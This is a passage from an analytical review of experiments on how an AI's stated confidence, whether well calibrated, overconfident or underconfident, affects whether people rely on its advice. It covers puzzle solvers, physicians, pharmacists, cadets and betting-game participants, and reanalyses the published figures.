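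The participants had little way to tell that the AI was overconfident or underconfident. Without feedback, they could judge it only by how often it agreed with them, which should have been about the same in every group because the AI was equally accurate in all of them. Even an answer key wouldn't have helped much. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer answers right out of ten about a third of the time, so seven right answers are poor evidence that a stated 80% is too high. To notice a ten-point gap, people need to see many more answers and know whether each one was right. They can learn to do it with enough experience. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that 200 people learned to predict the correctness of AIs whose confidence was normal, too high, too low or reversed.

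### Telling people about the mismatch

If users can't detect a mismatch, a developer could tell them about it. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 126 new participants and the same three AIs. Before practice, participants read a page stating whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation and a numerical example. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to say they had understood. During practice they learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw their own accuracy and the AI's. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

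About three quarters of the people with a mismatched AI now described it correctly. It may be more surprising that a quarter still got it wrong, since they had read the answer a few minutes earlier. The table shows each result as first experiment → second experiment. The numbers of answers were again reconstructed from the published averages.

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
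|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's accuracy (1 to 7) | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 5.0 | 5.2 → 4.4 |
| Adoption rate | 40% → 45% | 57% → 59% | 70% → 46% |
| Misuse rate | 30% → 32% | 28% → 29% | 41% → 32% |
| Disuse rate | 83% → 80% | 73% → 73% | 73% → 80% |
| Wrong answers corrected, per person | 3.5 → 4.1 | 5.7 → 5.7 | 5.6 → 4.1 |
| Right answers given up, per person | 1.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 3.5 → 1.7 |
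| Rise in accuracy, in points | 6.5 → 7.0 | 11.9 → 12.5 | 7.2 → 8.0 |

With the overconfident AI, the warning reduced overreliance, and people gave up half as many right answers as before. But they also turned down about one and a half corrections each, which nearly cancelled the benefit. Accuracy rose by less than a point, a difference well within chance. With the underconfident AI, the warning did not significantly change what people did.

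People were not randomly assigned between the experiment with the warning and the one without it, so the two samples could in principle differ. That is unlikely, because the calibrated groups' results were almost identical across the two experiments. Those results also suggest that ten rounds of feedback had little effect by themselves. People's behaviour changed because they learned that the AI was miscalibrated, whether from the warning, the feedback or both.

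### Did distrust spread from the figures to the answers?

Li and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to distrust. People who learned that the AI's confidence was too high or too low reasonably stopped trusting its confidence figures. But they also stopped trusting its answers without good reason, since the AI was right as often as before. The researchers compare this to how people judge coworkers, whose overconfidence can seem like arrogance and whose underconfidence can seem like a lack of skill.

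The ratings fit the first half of this explanation. Trust in the AI's accuracy dropped by 0.8 points in the overconfident group and 0.6 in the underconfident group, and hardly changed in the calibrated group. People who trusted the confidence figures less also tended to trust the answers less (a correlation of 0.65). People filled in the questionnaire before they saw the main photographs, so the distrust came before the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

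The link from distrust to behaviour is weaker. In the second experiment, each additional point of trust in the AI's accuracy was associated with a disuse rate 4.4 points lower. The two mismatched groups trusted its accuracy about 0.6 points less than the calibrated group did, which would predict a disuse rate 2.6 points higher. The actual difference was nearly 8 points. Measured distrust therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap, though the true relationship may be somewhat stronger because a short questionnaire measures trust imperfectly.

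A simpler explanation for most of the overconfident AI's results is that people discounted its stated confidence too much. The announcement gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally and subtracted 20 points from every figure would turn an average of 80% into 60%, the same as the underconfident AI's average. People did behave much like the first experiment's underconfident group, with similar adoption rates (46% versus 40%), disuse rates (80% versus 83%) and rises in accuracy (8.0 versus 6.5 points). They may have trusted the AI's answers at least as much as the discounted figures warranted.

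This explanation fails for the underconfident AI, though. The warning gave the example of an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Adding 20 points to the AI's average stated confidence of 60% gives 80%, so people who took the example literally should have switched about 70% of the time, like the first experiment's overconfident group. They switched 45% of the time, barely more than people who weren't warned. So people seem to have adjusted for overconfidence when they knew about it, but not for underconfidence.

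Distrust could explain the difference. With an overconfident AI, correcting the figures and distrusting the answers both make a person accept less. With an underconfident AI, correcting the figures makes a person accept more and distrust makes them accept less, so the two effects may have cancelled out in this experiment. Alternatively, people may find it hard to act on an answer labelled 50%, even if they read ten minutes earlier that the AI was underconfident. A further experiment could separate these explanations by telling people the exact size of the gap, or by showing them the corrected figure without the announcement.

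Li and colleagues still think users should know when an AI's confidence is off, as long as they also learn that inaccurate confidence figures don't imply poor answers. They consider calibrating the AI the real remedy. Their data give this view some support, because the warning recovered less than one of the nearly five points lost with the overconfident AI.

### How far the result reaches

The main finding was that people's accuracy improved most when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, but the experiments tested only three levels of confidence and one level of accuracy. Every AI was right 70% of the time, so the calibrated AI was also the one with medium confidence. The experiments can't show whether people did best with it because it was calibrated or because a figure of around 70% made them switch answers about as often as was good for them. Testing an AI that was right 80%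 of the time and stated 80% confidence would help to distinguish these explanations. The experiments also don't show how the harm grows with the size of the mismatch, since nobody tested mismatches of 5 or 20 percentage points.

The calibrated AI was also calibrated only on average. If its percentages were unrelated to which answers were right, its answers at 85% and at 55% were both right 70% of the time, and a user who paid attention to the difference would have been misled. If the percentages did track correctness, they helped the user choose when to switch. Whether they tracked correctness could partly explain the benefit of nearly 12 points and the size of the losses in the other groups.

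It also matters that the person and the AI were about equally accurate, because the task is then mostly deciding whom to follow, and a push in either direction does harm. If an AI were right 95% of the time, people would do well to accept nearly all its answers, so overstated confidence could hardly hurt them, while understated confidence could hurt them a lot. Li and colleagues warn that people may be more cautious in medicine or the military than when judging photographs of cities, and that expressing confidence as a label or phrase may work differently from giving a percentage.

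Every participant saw a confidence figure. Without a group that saw only the AI's answers, we can't tell whether a figure that is ten points off is worse than none.

### The pandemic game

A small experiment from the University of Essex found no harm from an overconfident AI, but it was designed to answer a different question. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues had 20 people play a game in which a disease spreads across a map. In each round the player has 30 units of resources and meets between 3 and 10 infected cities one at a time, without knowing how many are still to come. For each city the player picks one of two amounts to send and states a confidence from 0 to 100%. A choice counts as optimal if it leads to the least possible damage by the end of the round.

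After playing alone for a while, each person teamed up with an AI, either a "correctly" confident one or an overconfident one. The two made identical choices, which were optimal about 65% of the time. The first one's confidence came from a formula:

$$\text{confidence} = (0.5\,o_1 + 0.4\,o_2 + 0.2\,d)\,e^{-0.0625\,r}$$

Here $o_1$ is how well the round should go given the choice, $o_2$ is 1 if the choice is optimal and 0 if not, $d$ is the difficulty of the choice, and $r$ is a response time drawn at random from those of real people. The overconfident AI's stated confidence was ten points higher. So it is clear, as it wasn't in the city experiments, that confidence tracked correctness (an optimal choice adds up to 40 points) and that the mismatch was the same for every answer. It is less clear that the "correctly" confident AI was calibrated, because Nijjar and colleagues don't compare its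 average confidence with its 65% accuracy.

Teams reached the optimal choice about 80% of the time, whichever AI they had, compared with about 60% for people alone. One reason to discount the lack of difference between the AIs is that the experiment was small. With about ten teams per AI, an effect as large as the one in the city experiments, around 0.6 of a standard deviation, would go undetected roughly three times in four.

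The other reason is that the game automatically carried out either the person's choice or the AI's, whichever had the higher stated confidence, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the AI's advice. Overconfidence could therefore do harm only when the two disagreed and the AI's stated confidence would otherwise have been lower than the person's by less than ten points.

Even that effect may have disappeared as the game went on, because people who played with the overconfident AI gradually became more confident themselves. *As Confidence Aligns*, a paper by some of the researchers who ran the city experiments, found the same drift in people who had an AI adviser. Under the game's rule, the drift offers some protection, because if the person's confidence rises by as much as the AI's, every dispute ends as it would have with the other AI. But the extra confidence didn't reflect better play.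 People's own choices were about as good with either AI, and their performance didn't correlate with their stated confidence.

In both the pandemic game and the city experiments, the AI's confidence was off by a steady amount for the whole session. An AI can also be overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others, so one person sees both errors in a single session.

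## Experiments that mix confident errors with hesitant correct answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, scripted an AI that gave both confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones, and had 184 people use it on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. They also rated how useful the advice was.

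The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence matched its correctness, meaning that it was either confident and right or hesitant and wrong. On seven the two were mismatched, so its answer was either confidently wrong or hesitant but correct. The other five answers had medium confidence, to make the AI more believable. (Fregosi and colleagues call the matched answers "calibrated" and the mismatched ones "miscalibrated", applying the words to single answers as Dhuliawala and colleagues did.)

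The puzzles were so hard that people working alone in a pilot got about 26% right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles but by only 2 points on the mismatched ones.

### From bias scores to error rates

To find out which errors people made, Fregosi and colleagues used two scores from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. Automation bias measures overreliance and conservatism bias measures underreliance. In the formulas below, each bracket gives the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer, in that order:

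$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{odds}(\text{right, wrong, wrong})}{\text{odds}(\text{right, wrong, right})}$$

$$\text{conservatism bias} = \frac{\text{odds}(\text{wrong, right, wrong})}{\text{odds}(\text{wrong, right, right})}$$

A score above 1 means the harmful outcome was more common than the good one. Automation bias was 0.14 on the matched puzzles and 0.46 on the mismatched ones. Conservatism bias was 0.54 on the matched puzzles and 6.29 on the mismatched ones.

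The odds in these scores compare each pattern with every other decision on that set of puzzles, so a conservatism bias of 6.29 doesn't mean that people rejected correct advice 6.29 times for each time they accepted it. The scores are precise enough to work out the counts behind them. The 184 people made 1,288 decisions on the seven mismatched puzzles. If they rejected a correction they needed 446 times and accepted one 100 times, the score is (446/842) ÷ (100/1,188) = 6.29, and these counts also fit the published confidence interval. The ratio of rejections to acceptances was therefore about 4.5 to 1.

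The same method gives approximate error rates for the other scores, as well as the number of puzzles of each kind, which Fregosi and colleagues don't list. An error counts as overreliance when the AI was wrong and underreliance when it was right.

| AI's answer | Stated confidence | Puzzles | Bias score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High | 3 | 0.46 | 33% |
| Wrong | Medium | 3 | 0.07 | 9% |
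| Wrong | Low | 4 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Right | High | 4 | 0.54 | 38% |
| Right | Medium | 2 | 1.44 | 58% |
| Right | Low | 4 | 6.29 | 82% |

About three in ten people who solve a puzzle correctly give up their answer after seeing a confident wrong answer from the AI, compared with about one in ten when the AI's wrong answer is hesitant. Among people who get the puzzle wrong, about four in ten stay wrong after seeing a confident right answer, compared with about eight in ten when the right answer is hesitant.

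Fregosi and colleagues also report a score for *appropriate reliance*, which was 0.47 on the matched puzzles and 0.25 on the mismatched ones. The score depends partly on how good people were at the puzzles, so it is not simply the share of decisions in which they treated the advice sensibly. Someone who ignores a wrong answer from the AI gets credit if their own answer is right, but if their own answer is also wrong, they get credit only if they become less confident in it.

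### Did people sense the mismatch?

The matched and mismatched answers came from the same AI, and the researchers sorted them afterwards. The AI was right on four of the seven puzzles where it stated high confidence and four of the eight where it stated low confidence, so its confidence labels barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53). People followed the labels anyway, which helped them on the matched puzzles and hurt them on the mismatched ones. The quality of the advice can't explain this difference, because the AI was right on about half of the puzzles in both sets.

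The paper reports automation bias by match and again by confidence level, but both comparisons use the same decisions, because the mismatched answers are the high-confidence ones when the AI is wrong. The scores are therefore identical, including their confidence intervals, at 0.46 for mismatched and high-confidence answers and 0.14 for matched and low-confidence ones. When the AI is right, the mismatched answers are the low-confidence ones, so the two conservatism scores also come from the same 546 decisions. They differ slightly (6.29 and 5.96) only because the formula relates those decisions to seven puzzles in one case and eight in the other.

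The experiment therefore shows that people follow stated confidence. Fregosi and colleagues also suggest that people may have noticed "subtle misalignments" between the AI's confidence and its correctness and dismissed its advice for that reason. Their best evidence is that people rated matched advice as more useful than mismatched advice, with averages of 2.21 and 2.09 on a four-point scale (p = 0.002), although nobody had told them which was which.

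The difference is small, and part of it comes from the confidence labels. People rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87, and high confidence was slightly more common among the matched answers (four of eight) than among the mismatched ones (three of seven). That imbalance alone would produce about a third of the difference. The rest could arise because people can sometimes check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle, and a confident answer that checks out is more useful than one that doesn't. People could notice wrong answers this way without any sense of how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

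Participants' behaviour is the stronger evidence against that reading. If they had sensed the mismatch, they should have resisted the confidently wrong answers and reconsidered the hesitant correct ones, but they did the opposite. Participants in Li and colleagues' study, who also weren't told about the mismatch, mostly didn't notice that their AI was overconfident or underconfident.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people that also varied the AI's correctness and certainty. Participants were a little more confident in their decisions when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they may have had some sense of its mistakes. But the AI's certainty made a bigger difference. Participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't.

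### Different puzzles for each kind of answer

Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. Each combination of correctness and confidence was therefore tested on a different small set of puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could be mistaken for effects of confidence. The results for medium-confidence advice suggest this may have happened. If only the confidence label mattered, people should have given up right answers more often when the advice was marked medium confidence than when it was marked low. They did so less often (9% against 13%), though that difference could also be due to chance.

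The result for confidently wrong answers rests on just three puzzles. If one of those wrong answers was unusually tempting, it could have skewed the result, and adding more participants wouldn't have helped. The published confidence intervals don't account for this because they reflect the number of decisions, which was large.

The order of the answers may also have made the confident correct ones look more persuasive than they would have if they had all come later. To avoid putting people off, the researchers made sure that none of the first three answers was wrong or mismatched. So at least one of the four confident correct answers, and perhaps three, came before participants had seen the AI make a mistake.

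These flaws probably don't explain the whole result, because rejection of correct advice rose sharply and steadily, from 38% to 58% to 82%, as the label went from high to medium to low. But the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain. A better experiment would randomly assign the AI's answer and label separately for each puzzle and participant.

### Why hesitant correct answers did more damage

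Both kinds of mismatch led people to make more mistakes, but low confidence in correct answers had the larger effect. People rejected correct AI answers 44 percentage points more often when the AI expressed low rather than high confidence. When the AI was wrong, high confidence made people 20 points more likely to abandon a right answer than low confidence did.

The low human baseline widened the gap in damage further. Only people who are wrong at first can lose by rejecting correct advice, and only people who are right at first can lose by accepting wrong advice. When people get just 26% of puzzles right alone, most of them are in the first position. Assuming the error rates in the table stay the same, the costs per 100 people would be:

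| Right answers without the AI | Corrections lost if a right answer has low instead of high confidence | Right answers lost if a wrong answer has high instead of low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 33 | 5 |
| 65% | 15 | 13 |
| 80% | 9 | 16 |

When people working alone are right 65% of the time, roughly the rate in the city experiments, the two errors do about the same harm. Which error does more harm changes at around 69%, or at a higher rate if the AI is right more than half the time. In reality, the error rates would change as well, since people who know a subject probably hold on to their right answers more firmly.

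Rejecting the hesitant answers was a mistake even as a general rule, because they were right half the time, about twice as often as people were alone. Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 50%. Participants had no way to know how accurate the AI was, and "low confidence" gave them little reason to think it was twice as accurate as they were.

### Doctors and the evidence for an answer

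Professionals usually know more than the puzzle solvers did, so they start with more correct answers that a wrong AI answer could lead them to abandon. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians, who answered each question alone and then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources. The AI did not state how confident it was, but the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer, which gave them a similar reason to trust or doubt it.

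| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: ended up right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: ended up wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The pattern resembles the one in the puzzle experiment, except that the larger effect here was on overreliance. Apparent support raised the rate of giving up a right answer by 57 percentage points and the rate of accepting a needed correction by 43. Yet physicians missed 61 needed corrections and gave up only 17 right answers to wrong advice. Working alone, they had been right on 71% of questions, but the AI was right so often that it could have corrected them 171 times and misled them only 48 times.

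Following this cue also made more sense than following the labels on the puzzles. When most of the physicians who rated an answer thought a source supported it, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

The most alarming number comes from comparing only 23 decisions with 25, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign how well the sources supported the answer. They asked physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a physician already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously. In that case, being persuaded would have made the sources look supportive, rather than supportive sources persuading the physician.

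### Showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 30 pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched the prescription. Half saw only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject each bottle, and the other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The chart showed a real model's uncertainty, so the trial tested the effect of showing confidence rather than misstating it.

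| AI's recommendation | Correct decisions without the chart | Correct decisions with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a correctly filled bottle | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrongly filled bottle | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a wrongly filled bottle | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject a correctly filled bottle | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve the wrong medicine. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is just two decisions out of 30 (23 against 25). There is much more data on the chart's downside. Pharmacists with the chart wrongly rejected about 46 more of the 900 correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% against 94.2%). The chart may still be worth using, because the wrong medicine can kill a patient, while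 a needless second check takes a minute.

The chart also affected trust. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, followed the same 30 people, who learned after each bottle whether they had decided correctly. When the AI approved a wrong medicine, trust fell further with the chart than without it. But when the AI rejected a wrong medicine, trust also fell with the chart, whereas it rose without it.

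### A finding about clinicians that may be a misprint

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports that high confidence led clinicians to rely too much on an AI. The 28 participants, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with a model that was right 81% of the time. When the displayed confidence was below 90%, they trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence figure.

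The claim about overreliance depends on a 1.5-point drop in accuracy at high confidence, which the paper reports as significant (p = 0.020). It reports a larger drop at low confidence, 8.7 points, as not significant (p = 0.675). If both p-values were correct, the high-confidence estimate would be about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one. The two estimates are about equally precise for the other three outcomes, and swapping the p-values would make them about equally precise here too. The p-values were therefore probably swapped, which would make the low-confidence drop the significant one. That would be unsurprising, because models tend to be less certain about harder images.

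### Cadets and a well-tested adviser

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested every combination of correct or incorrect advice and high or low confidence. It compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants usually got advice from either an AI or a human analyst. "High confidence" meant that the adviser had been extensively tested, and "low confidence" meant that testing was still under way. The labels therefore described how much testing the adviser had undergone, not how certain it was about a particular aircraft.

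Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of high-confidence cases and 4.6% of low-confidence ones. Among the public the figures were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. These rates combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the cadets' greater sensitivity to confidence helped them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and rejected right advice in 44.4%, compared with 9.0% and 45.1% for the public. The 44.4% probably overstates underreliance. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those where the cadet and the AI already agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with advice in total, and the analysis has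 516. The 44.4% would then include people who had nothing to change, as Li and colleagues' disuse rate does.

The difference in following wrong advice is more believable. After adjusting for practice scores and background, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed 8.3% of wrong recommendations and the public followed 18.2%. They credit military training, but the public took part three years before the cadets, and the experiment can't separate training from the other ways cadets differ.

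### When confidence puts people off

In some settings, people may be less likely to follow advice given with high confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with an AI's verdict on whether each was true. The AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and the researchers randomly assigned it one of five confidence levels. People deviated more from its verdict when its confidence was higher, especially when it labeled an account a lie.

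The scale may explain part of this. The AI's verdicts ran from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), so if deviation means distance on that scale, anyone who stays near the middle will end up further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But that wouldn't explain why accusations met more resistance. Loconte and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are honest, that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences, and that their participants overrated their own ability to spot lies. Accepting a confident accusation also means condemning someone, which is a bigger step than changing an answer on a logic puzzle because of a confident label.

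## Experiments in which users learn whether the advice was right

In the first city experiment, people never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little to rely on besides their own judgement and how sure the AI sounded. In everyday life, people often find out later, and a source that was sure but wrong may then lose influence. Psychologists have tested this with human witnesses and advisers as well as with AI.

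### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

When people know nothing else about an adviser, they tend to assume that one who sounds sure knows more. Price and Stone named this the *confidence heuristic* in 2004. In their experiment, as described in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), two advisers forecast whether stocks would rise or fall. The advisers always agreed on the direction, but one stated 15 percentage points more confidence, for example 80% instead of 65%. Participants still preferred the more confident adviser after seeing how the stocks did.

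The feedback gave them little reason to change their minds. Both advisers were right 18 times out of 24, and each time they were right, the more confident one was closer to the truth. This kind of overconfidence is visible only in an average over many forecasts.

Pulford and colleagues argue in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) that the confidence heuristic should matter most when people can't easily explain their reasons. If a question has a demonstrably correct answer, someone who knows it can sometimes convince others by argument without sounding sure. Many experiments on AI confidence show users only an answer and a percentage, with no argument, so the heuristic should be strongest there.

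### Witnesses and advisers who turn out to be wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that witnesses lose more credibility from an error if they were sure about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the paper's two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and either got a time right or was wrong by an hour and a half. Readers found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the time was right, but less credible when it was wrong.

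That experiment was small, with about 12 readers per version, but the second had a similar result. In it, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Participants first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people presume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match, but using that evidence takes effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. The first was confident both times, and the second was confident only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, but adults who had to do a demanding mental task at the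 same time believed the first, as did five- and six-year-olds.

Sah and colleagues measured whose advice people take as well as whom they believe, which is the usual measure in witness studies. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, they saw advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and they could then revise their estimate. The adviser's confidence averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

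At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale:

| | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

As in the witness studies, people gave the lowest rating to the adviser who had been confident and wrong. On the last five photographs, every adviser was right and stated no confidence. People moved 84% of the way from their own estimate to the advice if the adviser had been right before, and 54% of the way if the adviser had been wrong five times. People who had seen those errors therefore made too little use of advice that was now always right. The adviser's earlier confidence affected the ratings but made no significant difference to how far people moved.

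The second study varied how much people could learn about the adviser. Some of its 377 participants got free feedback after every photograph, some got none, and some could buy it in advance for one lottery ticket per photograph. Influence is again how far people moved towards the advice:

| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident adviser | Influence of hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
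| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| For sale, never bought | 83% | 42% |
| For sale, bought at least once | 67% | 68% |

With free feedback, the effect of confidence was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser almost completely. They also moved as far towards wrong advice as towards right advice, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

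When feedback was for sale, people bought it for only 22% of the photographs. On average, they bought it 0.6 times out of five when the adviser sounded sure and 1.6 times out of five when the adviser sounded hesitant. This makes sense for someone who takes 95% confidence at face value, because they would expect very few errors. But it also makes people less likely to discover a confident adviser's errors, which they are more likely to accept.

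People may have had good reasons not to buy the feedback. A perfect estimate earned only two tickets, and the feedback arrived after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker than the others in the table because people chose whether to buy.

### A betting game with a scripted AI

Dhuliawala and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's confidence is reliable, then briefly misleading, then reliable again. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an invented question with an AI's answer and its confidence. In one example, the AI was 91% confident about which painting had turned up in a hidden vault. Participants judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They learned immediately whether the AI was right, and won or lost their bet.

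A control group of 39 people saw only the AI's ordinary answers, which were right 70% of the time. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five confidently wrong ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. A third group of 40 people saw the same sequence, but with five hesitant, correct answers in place of the confidently wrong ones.

Only 20% of people judged the first confident error correctly, and the average bet on it was 8 cents. For the rest of the game, the group that saw confident errors bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and made correct judgements 78% of the time, compared with 89%. In an analysis that compared people with their own earlier behaviour, bets fell by 1.4 cents. After the bad answers ended, this group earned 4.0 cents per question, while the group with hesitant correct answers earned 4.2 and the control group earned 5.2.

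The researchers then varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people per group. In this table, earnings start at question 19:

| Confident errors | Earnings per question | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
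| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

(With five errors, the accuracies here are higher than the 78% above, probably because they leave out the confidently wrong answers themselves.)

After a single error, bets fell by half a cent, which could be due to chance. Beyond five errors, bets fell no further, but earnings kept falling. After nine errors, people's accuracy recovered from 72% to 84% later in the game, while their bets barely changed. They seem to have relearned how to read the AI's confidence but remained unwilling to bet much on it.

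Participants bet on their own judgement of each answer, so someone who was certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A small bet therefore shows that a person doubts whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, not that they think the AI is usually wrong.

Smaller bets also lower earnings without making a single judgement worse. If bets are unrelated to whether a judgement is right, earnings per question should be about

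$$\text{average bet} \times (\text{share of judgements right} - \text{share wrong})$$

This gives 5.6 cents for the control group and 4.1 cents for the group that saw five errors, close to what each group earned. If only the bets had fallen, the estimate for the second group would be 4.5 cents. So roughly 70% of the loss after five errors came from betting less, and the rest came from worse judgements. After nine errors, about two thirds of the loss came from worse judgements. In most real decisions to accept or reject an answer, people can't make a smaller bet, so the drop in earnings probably exaggerates how much five errors would reduce joint accuracy.

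The distrust also spread to other subjects. In another version, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions but made confident errors in only one of the two. People's bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected subject and by 0.5 cents on the other.

### What the control group had to lose

The control group's AI was underconfident on average, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96. No right answer had less than 45% confidence, so users needed only to accept answers at 45% or above and reject the rest. That rule gets 91% of judgements right on average, compared with 70% for accepting every answer. With feedback on every answer, the control group scored 92% after question 19, so they had learned to use the AI's confidence about as well as possible.

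Five confidently wrong answers hardly changed the AI's calibration. The AI's preset confidence ranges imply an expected calibration error of about 0.27 for the control group over the whole game. Dhuliawala and colleagues report nearly the same value for every group, between 0.28 and 0.30 (printed as percentages, apparently by mistake). The five errors did lower the AI's discrimination, from an AUROC of 0.96 over all 60 questions to about 0.76.

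The experiment therefore tests what happens when people have learned to rely on an AI's confidence as an excellent guide and it then misleads them. It doesn't compare a calibrated AI with an overconfident one. If the AI's confidence had been a poor guide from the start, users would have had less trust to lose, and five confident errors might have mattered less.

Participants also had good reason to become wary. In the first ten answers, they would have seen two or three with confidence above 70%, all of them right. The next five answers were all above 70% and all wrong, so by question 15, high-confidence answers had been wrong more often than right. The suspicion was a mistake only because the researchers then restored the old pattern, which participants couldn't have known.

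### Do people punish confident errors more than hesitant correct answers?

Users lowered their bets less after hesitant correct answers than after confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that users are more forgiving of an AI that was hesitant and right than of one that was confident and wrong, even though misjudging either kind of answer costs them the same. Sah and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in credibility ratings. In their first study, confidence lowered a wrong adviser's rating by 0.6 points, while hesitancy lowered a right adviser's by 0.3. In the second study, where feedback was free, the drops were 0.6 and 0.1, and the 0.1 drop could be due to chance.

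The betting game is weaker evidence than it seems that confident errors cause extra distrust, because the two groups also saw AIs of different accuracy. By question 15, the AI that gave hesitant correct answers had been right about 12 times, and the one that gave confident errors about 7 times. Some of the extra distrust could be a reaction to wrong answers in general. The game had no group that saw five *hesitant* wrong answers, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Sah and colleagues did compare confident and hesitant advisers who were wrong. People rated the confident adviser lower, but they didn't take significantly less advice from that adviser afterwards.

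The difference in earnings was also small. Compared with the control group, people earned 1.0 cent less per question after hesitant correct answers and 1.2 cents less after confident errors. The hesitant answers may have reduced earnings this much because they led people to trust low-confidence answers. In the ordinary stream, every answer with less than 45% confidence was wrong, so someone who had just seen five such answers turn out right might start accepting wrong ones, which would be overreliance. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report how many of the later mistakes were wrongly accepted answers and how many were wrongly rejected ones, so this explanation is a guess.

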